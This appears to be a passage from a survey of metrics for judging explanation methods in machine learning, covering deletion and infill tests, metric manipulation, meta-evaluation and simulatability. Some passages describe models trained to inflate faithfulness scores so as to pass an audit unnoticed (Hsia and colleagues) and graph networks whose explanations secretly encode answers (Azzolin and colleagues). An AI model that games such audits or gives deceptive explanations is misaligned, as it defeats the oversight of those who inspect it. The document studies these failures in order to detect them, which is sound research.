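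LATEC uses several robustness metrics that compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, the output or the network's internal representation. These metrics can avoid penalising an explanation that changes because the model's behaviour changed. However, they cannot detect an explanation that should have changed but did not, because an unchanged explanation still gets a perfect score. Detecting this requires a test in which the model changes and a good explanation has to change too, as in GEF.

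It can be hard to tell whether a high robustness score is deserved. On LATEC's point clouds, the three attention-based methods took the top three places on five of the six robustness metrics and the bottom three on the sixth. Two of them do not target a particular output, so their explanations would be the same for any class. But the third does target an output and ranked first on all five metrics, so the lack of a target cannot fully explain the high scores.

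Metrics can favour longer prose explanations, just as they can favour heatmaps of a particular shape. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which researchers insert a word into the input. If the word changes the model's prediction and the model's explanation does not mention it, the explanation fails. An explanation that repeated the entire input would never fail. A later version of the test corrects for this by checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little influence.

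### Deleting or replacing words in language models

*ICE* applies several of these controls to language models. It keeps the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest and either removes the rest (deletion) or replaces them with words from other examples in the dataset (infill). In each case, *ICE* compares the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation should score about 50%.

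*ICE* gives the example of a review that calls a film gorgeous, witty and seductive. The model scores this review 0.78 for "positive" and an empty review 0.50. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Score with the two words kept | Share of the signal retained | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other words deleted | 0.72 | 0.79 | 92% |
| Other words replaced | 0.61 | 0.39 | 68% |

The share retained is the score's distance from 0.50 divided by the original distance of 0.28. Both rows use the same explanation and model.

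The tests covered seven models and four English datasets, with explanations from attention weights and gradients. The largest gap between deleting words and replacing them (infill) occurred with a small Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, while gradients stayed at about 83% with both. Attention therefore ranks slightly ahead of gradients under deletion but 41 points behind under infill.

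That case is not typical. On short texts, the median gap between deletion and infill was only 1.7 points. *ICE* treats a win rate above 55% as positive evidence for an explanation, and switching procedures moved attention across that threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons. Most conclusions about whether attention beats random words would therefore be the same with either procedure. A ranking is more likely to change, because methods often differ by only a few points.

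Infill usually gives higher estimates than deletion on long film reviews. On these reviews, attention on the same Llama model had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill. *ICE* attributes this to the fact that deleting 80% of a long review badly damages the text, while infill preserves its length. But infill can also keep or add words that point to the right answer, so neither procedure is a neutral reference for the other.

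Comparison with random selections reveals a further weakness of raw scores. In a separate test on the written reasoning of larger models, *ICE* compared its win rates with comprehensiveness, counting a comprehensiveness above 0.5 as positive. In 49 of the 53 cases where the two disagreed, comprehensiveness was positive and the win rate was not. In one of these, removing the supposedly important steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the win rate was 19%. Removing almost anything from the reasoning hurt the model, so a high raw score did not distinguish the important steps from the others.

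*ICE* reports that 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method did worse than random under deletion, and most of these involved gradients. Most of the 18 win rates lay between 40% and 50%, so these explanations were closer to uninformative than to systematically wrong.

*ICE* recommends using at least two procedures and treating the results as bounds. Agreement between the results is better evidence than either alone, but the right answer may not lie between them. In a small test on GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and about 13% when a placeholder replaced the missing words. *ICE* rejects placeholders for models of this type because the outputs become degenerate. That is reasonable, but the reported range then depends on which procedures the evaluator considers legitimate.

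### Choosing the settings that make a method win

When many settings are legitimate, a researcher can pick the ones that suit a favoured method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They used a deletion metric on which lower scores are better, and took from the literature three common ways to replace pixels, three numbers of pixels to remove at each step, and the option of rescaling the attributions. They then searched the 18 resulting combinations, all of which a reviewer would probably accept, for the one that most favoured a chosen method over its two rivals.

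On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win:

| Settings | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual choice | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour relevance propagation | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour gradients | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

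The attack did not always work. On ImageNet and on small images of clothing, gradients had the lowest score in every published comparison, whichever method the search was meant to help. Some of the largest changes in score are also less serious than they look. For one set of settings on handwritten digits, the scores of all three methods fell to about 48% of their original values, as one would expect if the evaluator removed twice as many pixels at each step and so added up half as many steps. Such a change makes a method look better against results from another paper, but it does not change how the three methods rank against each other.

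Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks, so that picking one convenient combination gains little. The averages also show how unrepresentative a few settings can be. Gradients won all the published ImageNet comparisons, but across the full set of combinations they had the worst average ImageNet rank of the three methods.

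Averaging ranks over a list of acceptable settings still requires researchers to choose which settings to list, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly identical settings get extra weight, as in any average of ranks. The amount of computation also grows quickly with each new setting.

A researcher can search selectively in good faith. Singh and colleagues advise keeping the threshold with the highest MSI. If a researcher does this separately for each method, every score is a best case, and the method whose score varies most with the threshold gains most from the search.

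Changing the model can also raise a score. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia and colleagues greatly increased comprehensiveness and sufficiency without altering the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary text. A model can learn to behave differently on texts with missing words because they look different from complete ones. A developer could exploit this to get a good audit result, and an auditor who looked only at ordinary predictions would see nothing unusual.

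### Explainers trained on the metric that judges them

Some researchers now build the metric into the explanation method. DeepFaith, the network of Guo and colleagues, learned from explanations selected using the same ten metrics on which it later ranked best. Similarly, *FaithLM* scores prose explanations by how far a language model's prediction shifts when the explanation is contradicted. It then repeatedly revises both the explanation and the prompt that elicits it to increase that shift. The score rises consistently in its experiments, but the procedure is designed to raise it. *FaithLM* also reports closer agreement with human rationales, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

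Optimising a metric is a sensible way to produce explanations if the metric captures exactly what the user wants to know. Yeh and colleagues showed that Shapley values have the best possible infidelity for a particular choice of removals, and nobody rejects them for that reason. But if the metric leaves out something the user wants to know, optimising it will favour explanations that score well at the expense of what was left out.

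Suppose an explainer for the loan model is trained to minimise infidelity over pairs of features. The best attribution is (0.3, 0.3, −0.1), which exactly predicts the effect of removing each of the three pairs and so scores better than both occlusion and Shapley values. But it gives the clean payment record negative importance, even though the record adds 0.2 to the score whatever the other features are.

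| Attribution | Infidelity over pairs (used in training) | Infidelity over single features |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (0, 0, 0.2) | 0.12 | 0 |
| Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Trained on pairs (0.3, 0.3, −0.1) | 0 | 0.09 |

The problem shows up on single removals, a metric not used in training, where the trained attribution comes last. Holding back a metric is like holding back test data, but it works only if the held-back metric differs enough from the ones used in training. An explainer that learned to do well on pixel deletion would probably also do well on deleting small patches, whether or not it was faithful.

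### What a fair comparison would vary and report

The evaluator should choose the settings before seeing any scores and publish the results for all of them. The settings should at least vary the number of removed features and include two or more replacement procedures that fail in different ways, such as deletion and infill. The number of features is easy to neglect, but it can change which method ranks higher. In tests of GPT-2 on German text, *ICE* found that gradients had a higher win rate than attention when the explanation contained 10% of the words (54.5% against 47.2%), but attention led from 20% upwards and was 25 points ahead at 50%.

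For language models, the evaluator should vary the prompt as well. With the standard prompt for classifying short film reviews, attention had a win rate of 72.7% on GPT-2 and gradients had 62.0%. With a more minimal prompt, the order reversed, with attention at 43.4% and gradients at 55.2%. A ranking from one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model and reviews.

The evaluator should compare each method with random explanations of the same size and, for images, the same shape. If a method was trained or tuned on a metric, the report should give its score on that metric separately and base the comparison on other metrics. The evaluator should also state whether the model was trained on any altered inputs, because a method that does well on such a model may do worse on an ordinary one.

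Evaluations should report sampling error separately. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a proposal for research on the internal mechanisms of models, defines each score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. It provides confidence intervals that remain valid even if the evaluator watches the results come in or steers the test towards suspected failures. The same approach would suit attribution metrics. A narrow interval would show only that the score is precise for the stated interventions, since occlusion and Shapley values swap ranks on the loan model even without sampling error.

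An average over all settings should therefore not replace the separate results. If the evaluator gives equal weight to removing one, two and all three features of the loan model, the average infidelity is 0.16 for occlusion and 0.04 for Shapley values. Shapley values are clearly better on this average, but someone who wants to know the effect of removing a single feature should still use occlusion, which gives that effect without error.

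## Whether the metrics themselves can be validated

A metric that ranks explanation methods the same way under every setting may still measure something other than faithfulness. Known correct explanations would settle this, but they are usually unavailable. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which they can say how a sound metric should behave without knowing the correct explanation. Testing the metric itself instead of the explanation is called meta-evaluation.

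### Small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that without ground truth, researchers can check whether a metric behaves consistently but not whether it measures the right thing. Tomsett and colleagues had checked consistency by comparing rankings across images. Hedström and colleagues instead disturb the input or the network's weights, because they can then judge how serious the disturbance was from the network's prediction. Their framework, MetaQuantus, counts a disturbance as minor if the predicted class stays the same and as disruptive if it changes. For example, noise of at most 0.001 on each pixel is usually minor, and noise of up to 1 is usually disruptive.

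After each disturbance, they compute the explanations and their scores again. Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe the result, and higher is better for all of them:

- Score stability is the average p-value of a statistical test that compares the scores before and after a minor disturbance. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference.
- Rank stability is how often an explanation method keeps its rank after a minor disturbance.
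- Score reactivity is 1 minus the average p-value after a disruptive disturbance.
- Rank reactivity is how often an explanation gets a worse score after a disruptive disturbance.

The combined score is the mean of the four. The table gives it for two metrics of each property on ImageNet.

| Property | Higher-scoring metric | Lower-scoring metric |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel flipping, 0.698 | Faithfulness correlation, 0.480 |
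| Randomization | Scrambled parameters, 0.697 | Changed class, 0.604 |
| Complexity | Sparseness, 0.636 | Entropy, 0.562 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate, 0.615 | Maximum sensitivity, 0.610 |
| Localization | Relevance mass accuracy, 0.580 | Pointing game, 0.537 |

Over all four image datasets in the study, robustness and randomization metrics did best and complexity metrics did worst. Localization metrics reacted little to disrupted images, probably because even a scattered heatmap has a good chance of hitting a large object.

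A metric that returned random numbers would average 0.5 on three of the four measures and a third on rank stability, because the ImageNet test compared three explanation methods. Its combined score would be about 0.46. Faithfulness correlation scored 0.48, and its rank stability was almost exactly a third, so in this setting its rankings were no more repeatable than random ones. Entropy scored higher, although it ignores the model's output. Pixel flipping scored highest, but Stassin and colleagues found that random noise ranked well on it. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that a reliable metric may not be valid.

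The reactivity measures can also penalise a valid metric. In a linear model, Input×Gradient exactly predicts the effect of setting any features to zero, so its infidelity is 0. Scrambling the weights and recomputing the explanation leaves infidelity at 0, because the new explanation is just as exact for the new model. MetaQuantus would give infidelity no credit for reactivity here, although both scores are correct.

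### Real explanations against random ones

One can avoid this problem by leaving the model alone and varying only the explanation. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, do this with a measure called diagnosticity. For two explanations u and v of the same output,

diagnosticity = P(the metric gives u a better score than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

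Estimating a metric's diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations whose order of faithfulness is already known. Chan and colleagues admit that this is paradoxical, since people still dispute how to measure faithfulness. They therefore pair an explanation from an established method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, with one that gives every word a random score. The first is very likely more faithful because it depends on the model. They prove that a few wrongly ordered pairs have little effect on the estimate. If the random explanation is actually more faithful in under 5% of pairs, the error in diagnosticity is under five percentage points.

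They tested six metrics on three text datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each dataset and model. The models were BERT (an early transformer) and a smaller convolutional network.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of removal | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
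| Share of words to remove before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and need few model runs. But even comprehensiveness did not score the real explanation as better in nearly a quarter of the pairs. Averaging over thousands of texts would cancel such errors if they were random, but not if the metric consistently gave better scores to the wrong kind of explanation.

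Most of the 90% failures in the last row are ties, not cases where random numbers scored higher. Removing a single word seldom changes a prediction, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Suppose removing the top word changes the prediction for 10% of real explanations and, independently, for 2% of random ones. The real explanation would then score higher in 9.8% of pairs and the random one in 1.8%, so the metric would be right in about 84% of the pairs that don't tie. Such a metric is too coarse to compare explanations of a single text but might still rank methods correctly over a large dataset.

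Diagnosticity also depends on the setting. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), a normalised version of comprehensiveness had an average diagnosticity of only 0.39, while a variant that uses each word's importance score averaged 0.53. The metrics in that comparison still ranked different attribution methods best.

### Pairs made by editing a language model

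A string of random words is not a believable explanation in prose, so metrics for prose need a different kind of bad example. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce one by changing the facts a language model works from:

1. They take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. They edit two copies of the model, so that she is a researcher in one and a lawyer in the other. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons.
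3. They write an explanation to match each edit.
4. They apply the metric to both explanations with the first copy of the model. The explanation that calls her a researcher should get the better score.

Other tasks involved analogies, counting objects and questions that take several steps of reasoning. In the main experiments, the edit consisted of stating the new fact in the prompt. The table shows scores for five chain-of-thought metrics on two of the four tasks, with two small models from 2024; random guessing would score 0.5.

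| Metric | Facts, Qwen 2.5 | Facts, Gemma 2 | Analogies, Qwen 2.5 | Analogies, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Add mistakes to the reasoning | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. The other four metrics measure how the answer's score changes when someone alters the reasoning. No metric was significantly better than a coin toss on every task and model. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, since it scored above 0.5 in all eight measurements and significantly so in five. Replacing the reasoning with dots was the best of the five metrics on facts with one model and the worst with the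 other. Tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

Some of these failures may come from the edits. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model gave the matching explanation a higher probability than the other one. It nearly always did for facts, but less than half the time for analogies, so CC-SHAP's scores of 0.32 and 0.94 may be weak evidence of how well it works. Even the result for facts is limited evidence that the edits worked, because a sentence that repeats the prompt tends to get a high probability whether or not the model's answer depended on the repeated content.

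Ties also affect these scores. For facts with Qwen, the metric that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 when it used the change in probability, but 0.008 when it only recorded whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that metrics with continuous scores are better at telling explanations apart. This is a fair conclusion, but much of the gap probably comes from counting ties as failures. Two metrics for explanations written after the answer also allow only a few possible verdicts, and they never scored above 0.08. Although these scores are far below 0.5, they do not show that the metrics prefer unfaithful explanations.

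### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Researchers can make a description of a neuron worse in a controlled way, because they can measure the neuron's response to any input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show that nearly all metrics for such descriptions compare how strongly the neuron responds to each input with whether that input contains the described concept. They put evaluations from 19 studies into this form and test 18 metrics.

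The tests start from a correct description of a neuron and corrupt the concept's labels. The missing-labels test deletes half of the labels at random, which is like describing a neuron for pets as a neuron for dogs. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which is like describing the same neuron as a neuron for animals. After either change, the metric's score should fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if this happens for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

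Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures occur because neurons often respond to very few inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to exactly the ten dog photographs in a set of 10,000:

| Metric | Correct description | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
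| Recall: share of the neuron's active images that show the concept | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision: share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy: share of all images on which the lists agree | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| Intersection over union: images on both lists divided by images on either | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy hardly changes because almost all the images have no dog and no response. Recall cannot detect a description that is too broad. This is a serious weakness because a common evaluation is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures recall alone, so "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to pets. Correlation passes when inputs are drawn at random, but fails when half of them are chosen because they activate the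 neuron most, as is done in some well-known studies of language models.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used the metrics to score correct and incorrect descriptions of neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. Correlation was best at telling the two apart, scoring 0.88 out of 1. However, precision, which had failed the tests, scored 0.80, almost as high as the F1 score and intersection over union, which had passed and scored 0.81. Cosine similarity passed and came second, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The researchers therefore describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

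These tests are more convincing than a comparison with random numbers, because the damaged description is worse by construction and the damage resembles mistakes people make. Barr and colleagues did something similar when they shuffled the explanations of a logistic regression. The approach is hard to apply to attributions for a neural network, because nobody has a correct explanation to damage.

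### Explanations built to be false

Researchers can sometimes build a model whose explanations are certainly wrong. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) do this with self-explainable graph networks in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*. In these models, one part selects a piece of the graph as the explanation, and another part predicts from that piece alone. The piece should therefore contain the evidence for the prediction, but it can instead encode an answer the first part has already computed.

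In the simplest example, the task is to say whether a graph has more red or more blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The first part of the model counts the colours and passes on the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The second part reads this code and always predicts the correct label. The user sees a green node as the explanation, which tells them nothing about the label because every graph has one.

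Azzolin and colleagues trained real models to behave this way with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases. One model still recognised 93.8% of handwritten digits while highlighting background pixels, against 94.7% after normal training. They then checked how often existing metrics rejected the false explanations. They sort the metrics by what they estimate and what they alter:

- Necessity metrics alter the explanation and expect the prediction to change. They remove the whole explanation or random edges of it.
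- Sufficiency metrics alter the rest of the graph and expect the prediction to stay the same. They remove the rest, remove random edges from it, or swap it for part of another graph.

Each kind of alteration has a blind spot. Take a graph with five red and three blue nodes, for which the model gives the green node as its explanation:

| What the evaluator keeps | Red | Blue | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
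| Everything | 5 | 3 | Red |
| All nodes but only some edges | 5 | 3 | Red |
| Only the green node | 0 | 0 | Red, by the rule for ties |
| Green, violet and blue nodes | 0 | 3 | Blue |

Only the last row shows that the prediction depended on something outside the explanation. In the experiments, several metrics rejected almost none of the false explanations on at least one dataset. Azzolin and colleagues propose a metric that tries many pieces of the graph that include the explanation and records the largest change in the output. It rejected about half or more of the false explanations where an older metric rejected almost none.

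A metric that rejected every explanation would score perfectly on this benchmark, so the test must also include correct explanations. Azzolin and colleagues report that their metric accepts explanations that contain all the relevant information, including some that two older metrics wrongly reject. They concede that it may reject a faithful explanation when an unusual piece of the graph confuses the model. It also misses padding, since it rejected none of the explanations from one normally trained model that simply gave the entire graph.

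False explanations can also arise without any manipulation. A normally trained model that recognised 87% of the digits highlighted background pixels, and the new metric rejected 99.5% of its explanations.

### Human ratings

People's opinions of explanations measure plausibility, so they may not be a suitable standard for a metric. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) introduces PASTA, which covers 20 explanation techniques on four image datasets and includes a score trained to predict human preferences. According to *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), the people who supplied PASTA's training data rated explanations for faithfulness, robustness, complexity and objectivity.

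Raters cannot see the network's computation in a heatmap, so a rating for faithfulness measures only how faithful the explanation looks. Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give explanations very close to the ones people had defined as correct, even though the models also relied on features the explanations left out. Human raters would probably approve of these explanations, and a score trained on their ratings would probably be high too.

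If PASTA's score and a deletion metric ranked explanations in the same order, the deletion metric would be shown to track what people like. If they disagreed, both could still be accurate, because they measure different things. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* objects that PASTA covers only the human side of quality, and aims for an overall score that also includes the machine side. It collects 1,050 annotations on a single dataset to learn when to withhold a poor explanation. A combined score may suit that purpose, but it could also let an explanation's attractiveness offset its unfaithfulness.

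Ratings also don't measure usefulness. To do that, researchers would have to give people a task, such as predicting the model's next output or finding a planted bug, and compare their results with and without the explanation. If people do better with explanations that a metric scores highly, that is a good reason to use it for that task, even if the metric is a poor guide to faithfulness in general.

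### What passing a test shows

These tests can give good reasons to reject a metric. For example, recall cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", however faithfulness is defined. Passing a test proves much less, because most of the tests compare a reasonable explanation with a very bad one, while an evaluator usually has to choose between two reasonable ones.

The table shows the gap by comparing the loan model's two attributions with random ones, each made of three numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

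| Infidelity (lower is better) | Occlusion | Shapley values | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features removed singly | 0 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Features removed in pairs | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Both versions of infidelity would do very well on diagnosticity, since each gives the real attribution a better score than a random one at least 89% of the time. But they rank occlusion and Shapley values in opposite orders.

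Defenders of meta-evaluation can reply that each test removes some bad metrics, and that a metric that passes several different tests deserves more trust than an untested one, even though nobody expects a single test to prove a metric valid. They can also point out that the tests are getting harder. Telling an explanation from random numbers is easy, but an edited language model can supply two fluent explanations that differ in a single fact, which are harder to tell apart. Results from known-answer tests, the main alternative, may not transfer to ordinary models.

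This is a good reason to screen metrics before using them and to combine tests that fail in different ways. But metrics that pass screening can still disagree. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the two highest average diagnosticities with both of Chan and colleagues' models, yet they rank two rationales for the loan model in opposite orders. Testing them on more pairs with random explanations would not settle that disagreement.

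## Comparing attributions, counterfactuals, concepts and text on one scale

A lender may have to choose between forms of explanation as well as between methods. Suppose a model refuses a loan. An attribution might give the applicant's debt an importance of −0.4. A counterfactual might be that the model would have approved the loan with $4,000 less debt. A concept explanation might put most of the weight on "financial strain", and a written explanation might be that the debt was too high for the income. All four can be correct, but they make different claims. The attribution divides up a score, the counterfactual describes one other case, the concept explanation names an idea the model is supposed to have formed, and the written explanation gives a reason without amounts.

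Most metrics accept only one of these forms. For example, *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) runs eight attribution methods on text classifiers and scores them for faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. A language model can rewrite the attributions as prose for readers who find the numbers hard to follow, but the metrics score only the numbers, so the score would stay the same even if the prose left out the most important word. VXAI lists no reference-free measure of faithfulness that researchers have used on both attributions and prose. Generalised Explanation Faithfulness can score both, but it depends on how one measures the distance between two texts.

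### Translating explanations into one form

The simplest way to compare two forms of explanation is to convert one into the other. To score a written explanation with a removal metric, an annotator or a language model can list the features mentioned as reasons in the text. The evaluator then changes those features and records the effect on the score of the model being explained. The evaluator can also convert a counterfactual into the set of features it changes.

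The loan model, which uses payment record and treats a sufficient salary and a guarantor as interchangeable, shows what this loses. Suppose an applicant has a clean payment record but neither a sufficient salary nor a guarantor. The model gives this applicant a score of 0.3, and the lender approves loans at 0.5 or above. The last column gives the rise in the score when the evaluator changes the named features to favourable values.

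| Explanation | Correct? | Features named | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a guarantor, the model would have approved the loan | Yes | Guarantor | 0.6 |
| Either a sufficient salary or a guarantor would have been enough | Yes | Salary, guarantor | 0.6 |
| The applicant needed both a sufficient salary and a guarantor | No | Salary, guarantor | 0.6 |

The last two explanations contradict each other but convert into the same set, so no metric computed from the set can distinguish them. The conversion also discards amounts. If $4,000 less debt would reverse a refusal but $400 less would not, a counterfactual naming either amount becomes "debt", even though only the one naming $4,000 is correct.

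Even converting one kind of highlighting into another may lose information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations that score pairs of words instead of single words. These are useful in fact-checking, where a model may accept a claim because a name in it matches the same name in the evidence. Suppose the claim and the evidence both contain "Rodney" and "California". One explanation links each name in the claim to the same name in the evidence, and another links each name to the different one. If every link scores 1 and we convert links into word scores by adding them up, every word scores 1 in both explanations, so the word scores don't show which names were linked.

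Converting numbers into prose can preserve more information, because prose can express conditions and amounts. But the choice of wording can affect the result more than the explanation method does.

### Predicting what the model will do

A second approach asks whether an explanation, whatever its form, helps someone predict the model's output. This is simulatability, and researchers usually measure it as a gain:

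gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hase and Bansal used this idea in 2020 to ask which explanation methods help people predict a model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the predictor receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor receives an input, the model's output and the explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation can test any form of explanation, not only counterfactual ones.

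Pruthi and colleagues (2022) replaced the person with a student model and measured how much explanations helped it learn to imitate the original model. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write for their own answers.

A weakness of forward simulation is that the explanation may contain the answer. If a sentence begins "the model refused the loan because", anyone can predict the refusal, whatever reason follows. A counterfactual about how to get approved also reveals the refusal when there are only two possible outcomes. The attributions of SHAP and Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, so a predictor who knows the baseline output can recover the output by addition. A form of explanation that reveals more of the answer will tend to have a larger gain, even if it reveals nothing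 more about why the model produced that answer.

One remedy is to hide the answer. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, use a score called contrastiveness for written explanations of answers about images. They mask the answer options in the text, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option:

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all options

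Masking cannot remove every clue. If the answer is "dentist", the words "treats teeth" still reveal it, but they may also be the right reason for that answer.

### How wording changes the gain

The other remedy is to test the explanation on a different case. Hong and Roth took 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages and collected answers from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The judge, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

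The model wrote some of the explanations itself, either as chain-of-thought or as a justification after the answer. For the others, an attribution method ranked parts of the passage, and Hong and Roth turned the top-ranked parts into prose. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
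| Chain-of-thought | 21.5 |
| Attribution: template with the top sentence | 13.8 |
| Attribution: template with the top sentence and top words | 8.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attribution: rewritten by a language model | 2.1 |
| Attribution: template with the top word | −0.3 |

All the attribution rows use the same method. It scores well above the model's own justification when the template quotes a sentence, but below it when the template quotes a word or when a language model does the rewriting. Adding the top words to the top sentence also lowers the gain, although the longer version contains more information.

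Chain-of-thought has the largest gain, but most of it may have little to do with the particular model. Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's chain-of-thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning produced a gain of 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and an average gain of 18.2 points when it predicted other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore probably came from helping the judge understand the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which would help to predict how any competent model answers. Researchers would need to run the same check on the attributions before they could say which form reveals more about a particular model.

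Hong and Roth repeated the comparison with student models in place of the judge. With the judge, most explanation types had produced gains for all three models, but with students only chain-of-thought did so consistently. For the template attributions, results from the two procedures correlated weakly or negatively. Each correlation seems to use only six numbers (two accuracy measures for each of three models), so this disagreement could be noise.

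### Predictors that do not need the explanation

A predictor may also do well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compared concepts, attributions and free text in one test. A language model received examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicted the classifier's output for new texts without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

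Explanations improved the predictions only slightly. Predictors given only a task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts are hard for both models. Better explanations did not always raise the score. In a test with short biographies, one method's concept for "dentist" consisted of words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another's included "Dentistry" and "teeth", but the average score for that group of professions was 71.2% with both methods. Explanations made the clearest difference when the predictor had to separate similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which was harder without them.

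Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1" can stop predictors from relying on what they already know, but an explanation can then score well by revealing which label stands for which class. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a dummy method that gives the name of the predicted class as its only concept for each prediction. It outscored every real concept method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works.

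The result also depends on which model makes the predictions. Three of the four language models showed small gains from explanations, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, showed the reverse pattern. None had more than 15 billion parameters or used extended reasoning. A stronger model might use explanations better or need them even less.

Neither study includes counterfactual explanations, and adding them would make the choice of test cases more important. Suppose a counterfactual about debt raises accuracy from 50% to 100% on questions about debt but doesn't help with questions about income, while an attribution raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on both. The counterfactual has the larger overall gain if more than 40% of the questions are about debt.

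### Measuring information

A third approach measures how much uncertainty an explanation removes. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, propose it as common ground for rationales and free text. For an input X, an output Y and an explanation E, they define two scores:

relevance = I(X; E)

informativeness = I(Y; E)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Relevance is high if the explanation is closely tied to the particular input, and informativeness is high if the explanation reveals the output.

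Nobody can calculate these exactly for text, so Zhu and Rudzicz use a language model to convert each explanation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To estimate informativeness, they train a predictor to guess the output from the embedding:

informativeness ≈ average log loss without the explanation − average log loss with it

Log loss measures prediction error and accounts for the predictor's confidence. The informativeness formula is therefore close to the gain in forward simulation, and it has the same weakness because an explanation that simply states the output gets the highest possible score. REV, a related measure for free text, tries to correct for this by comparing each explanation with a vacuous one.

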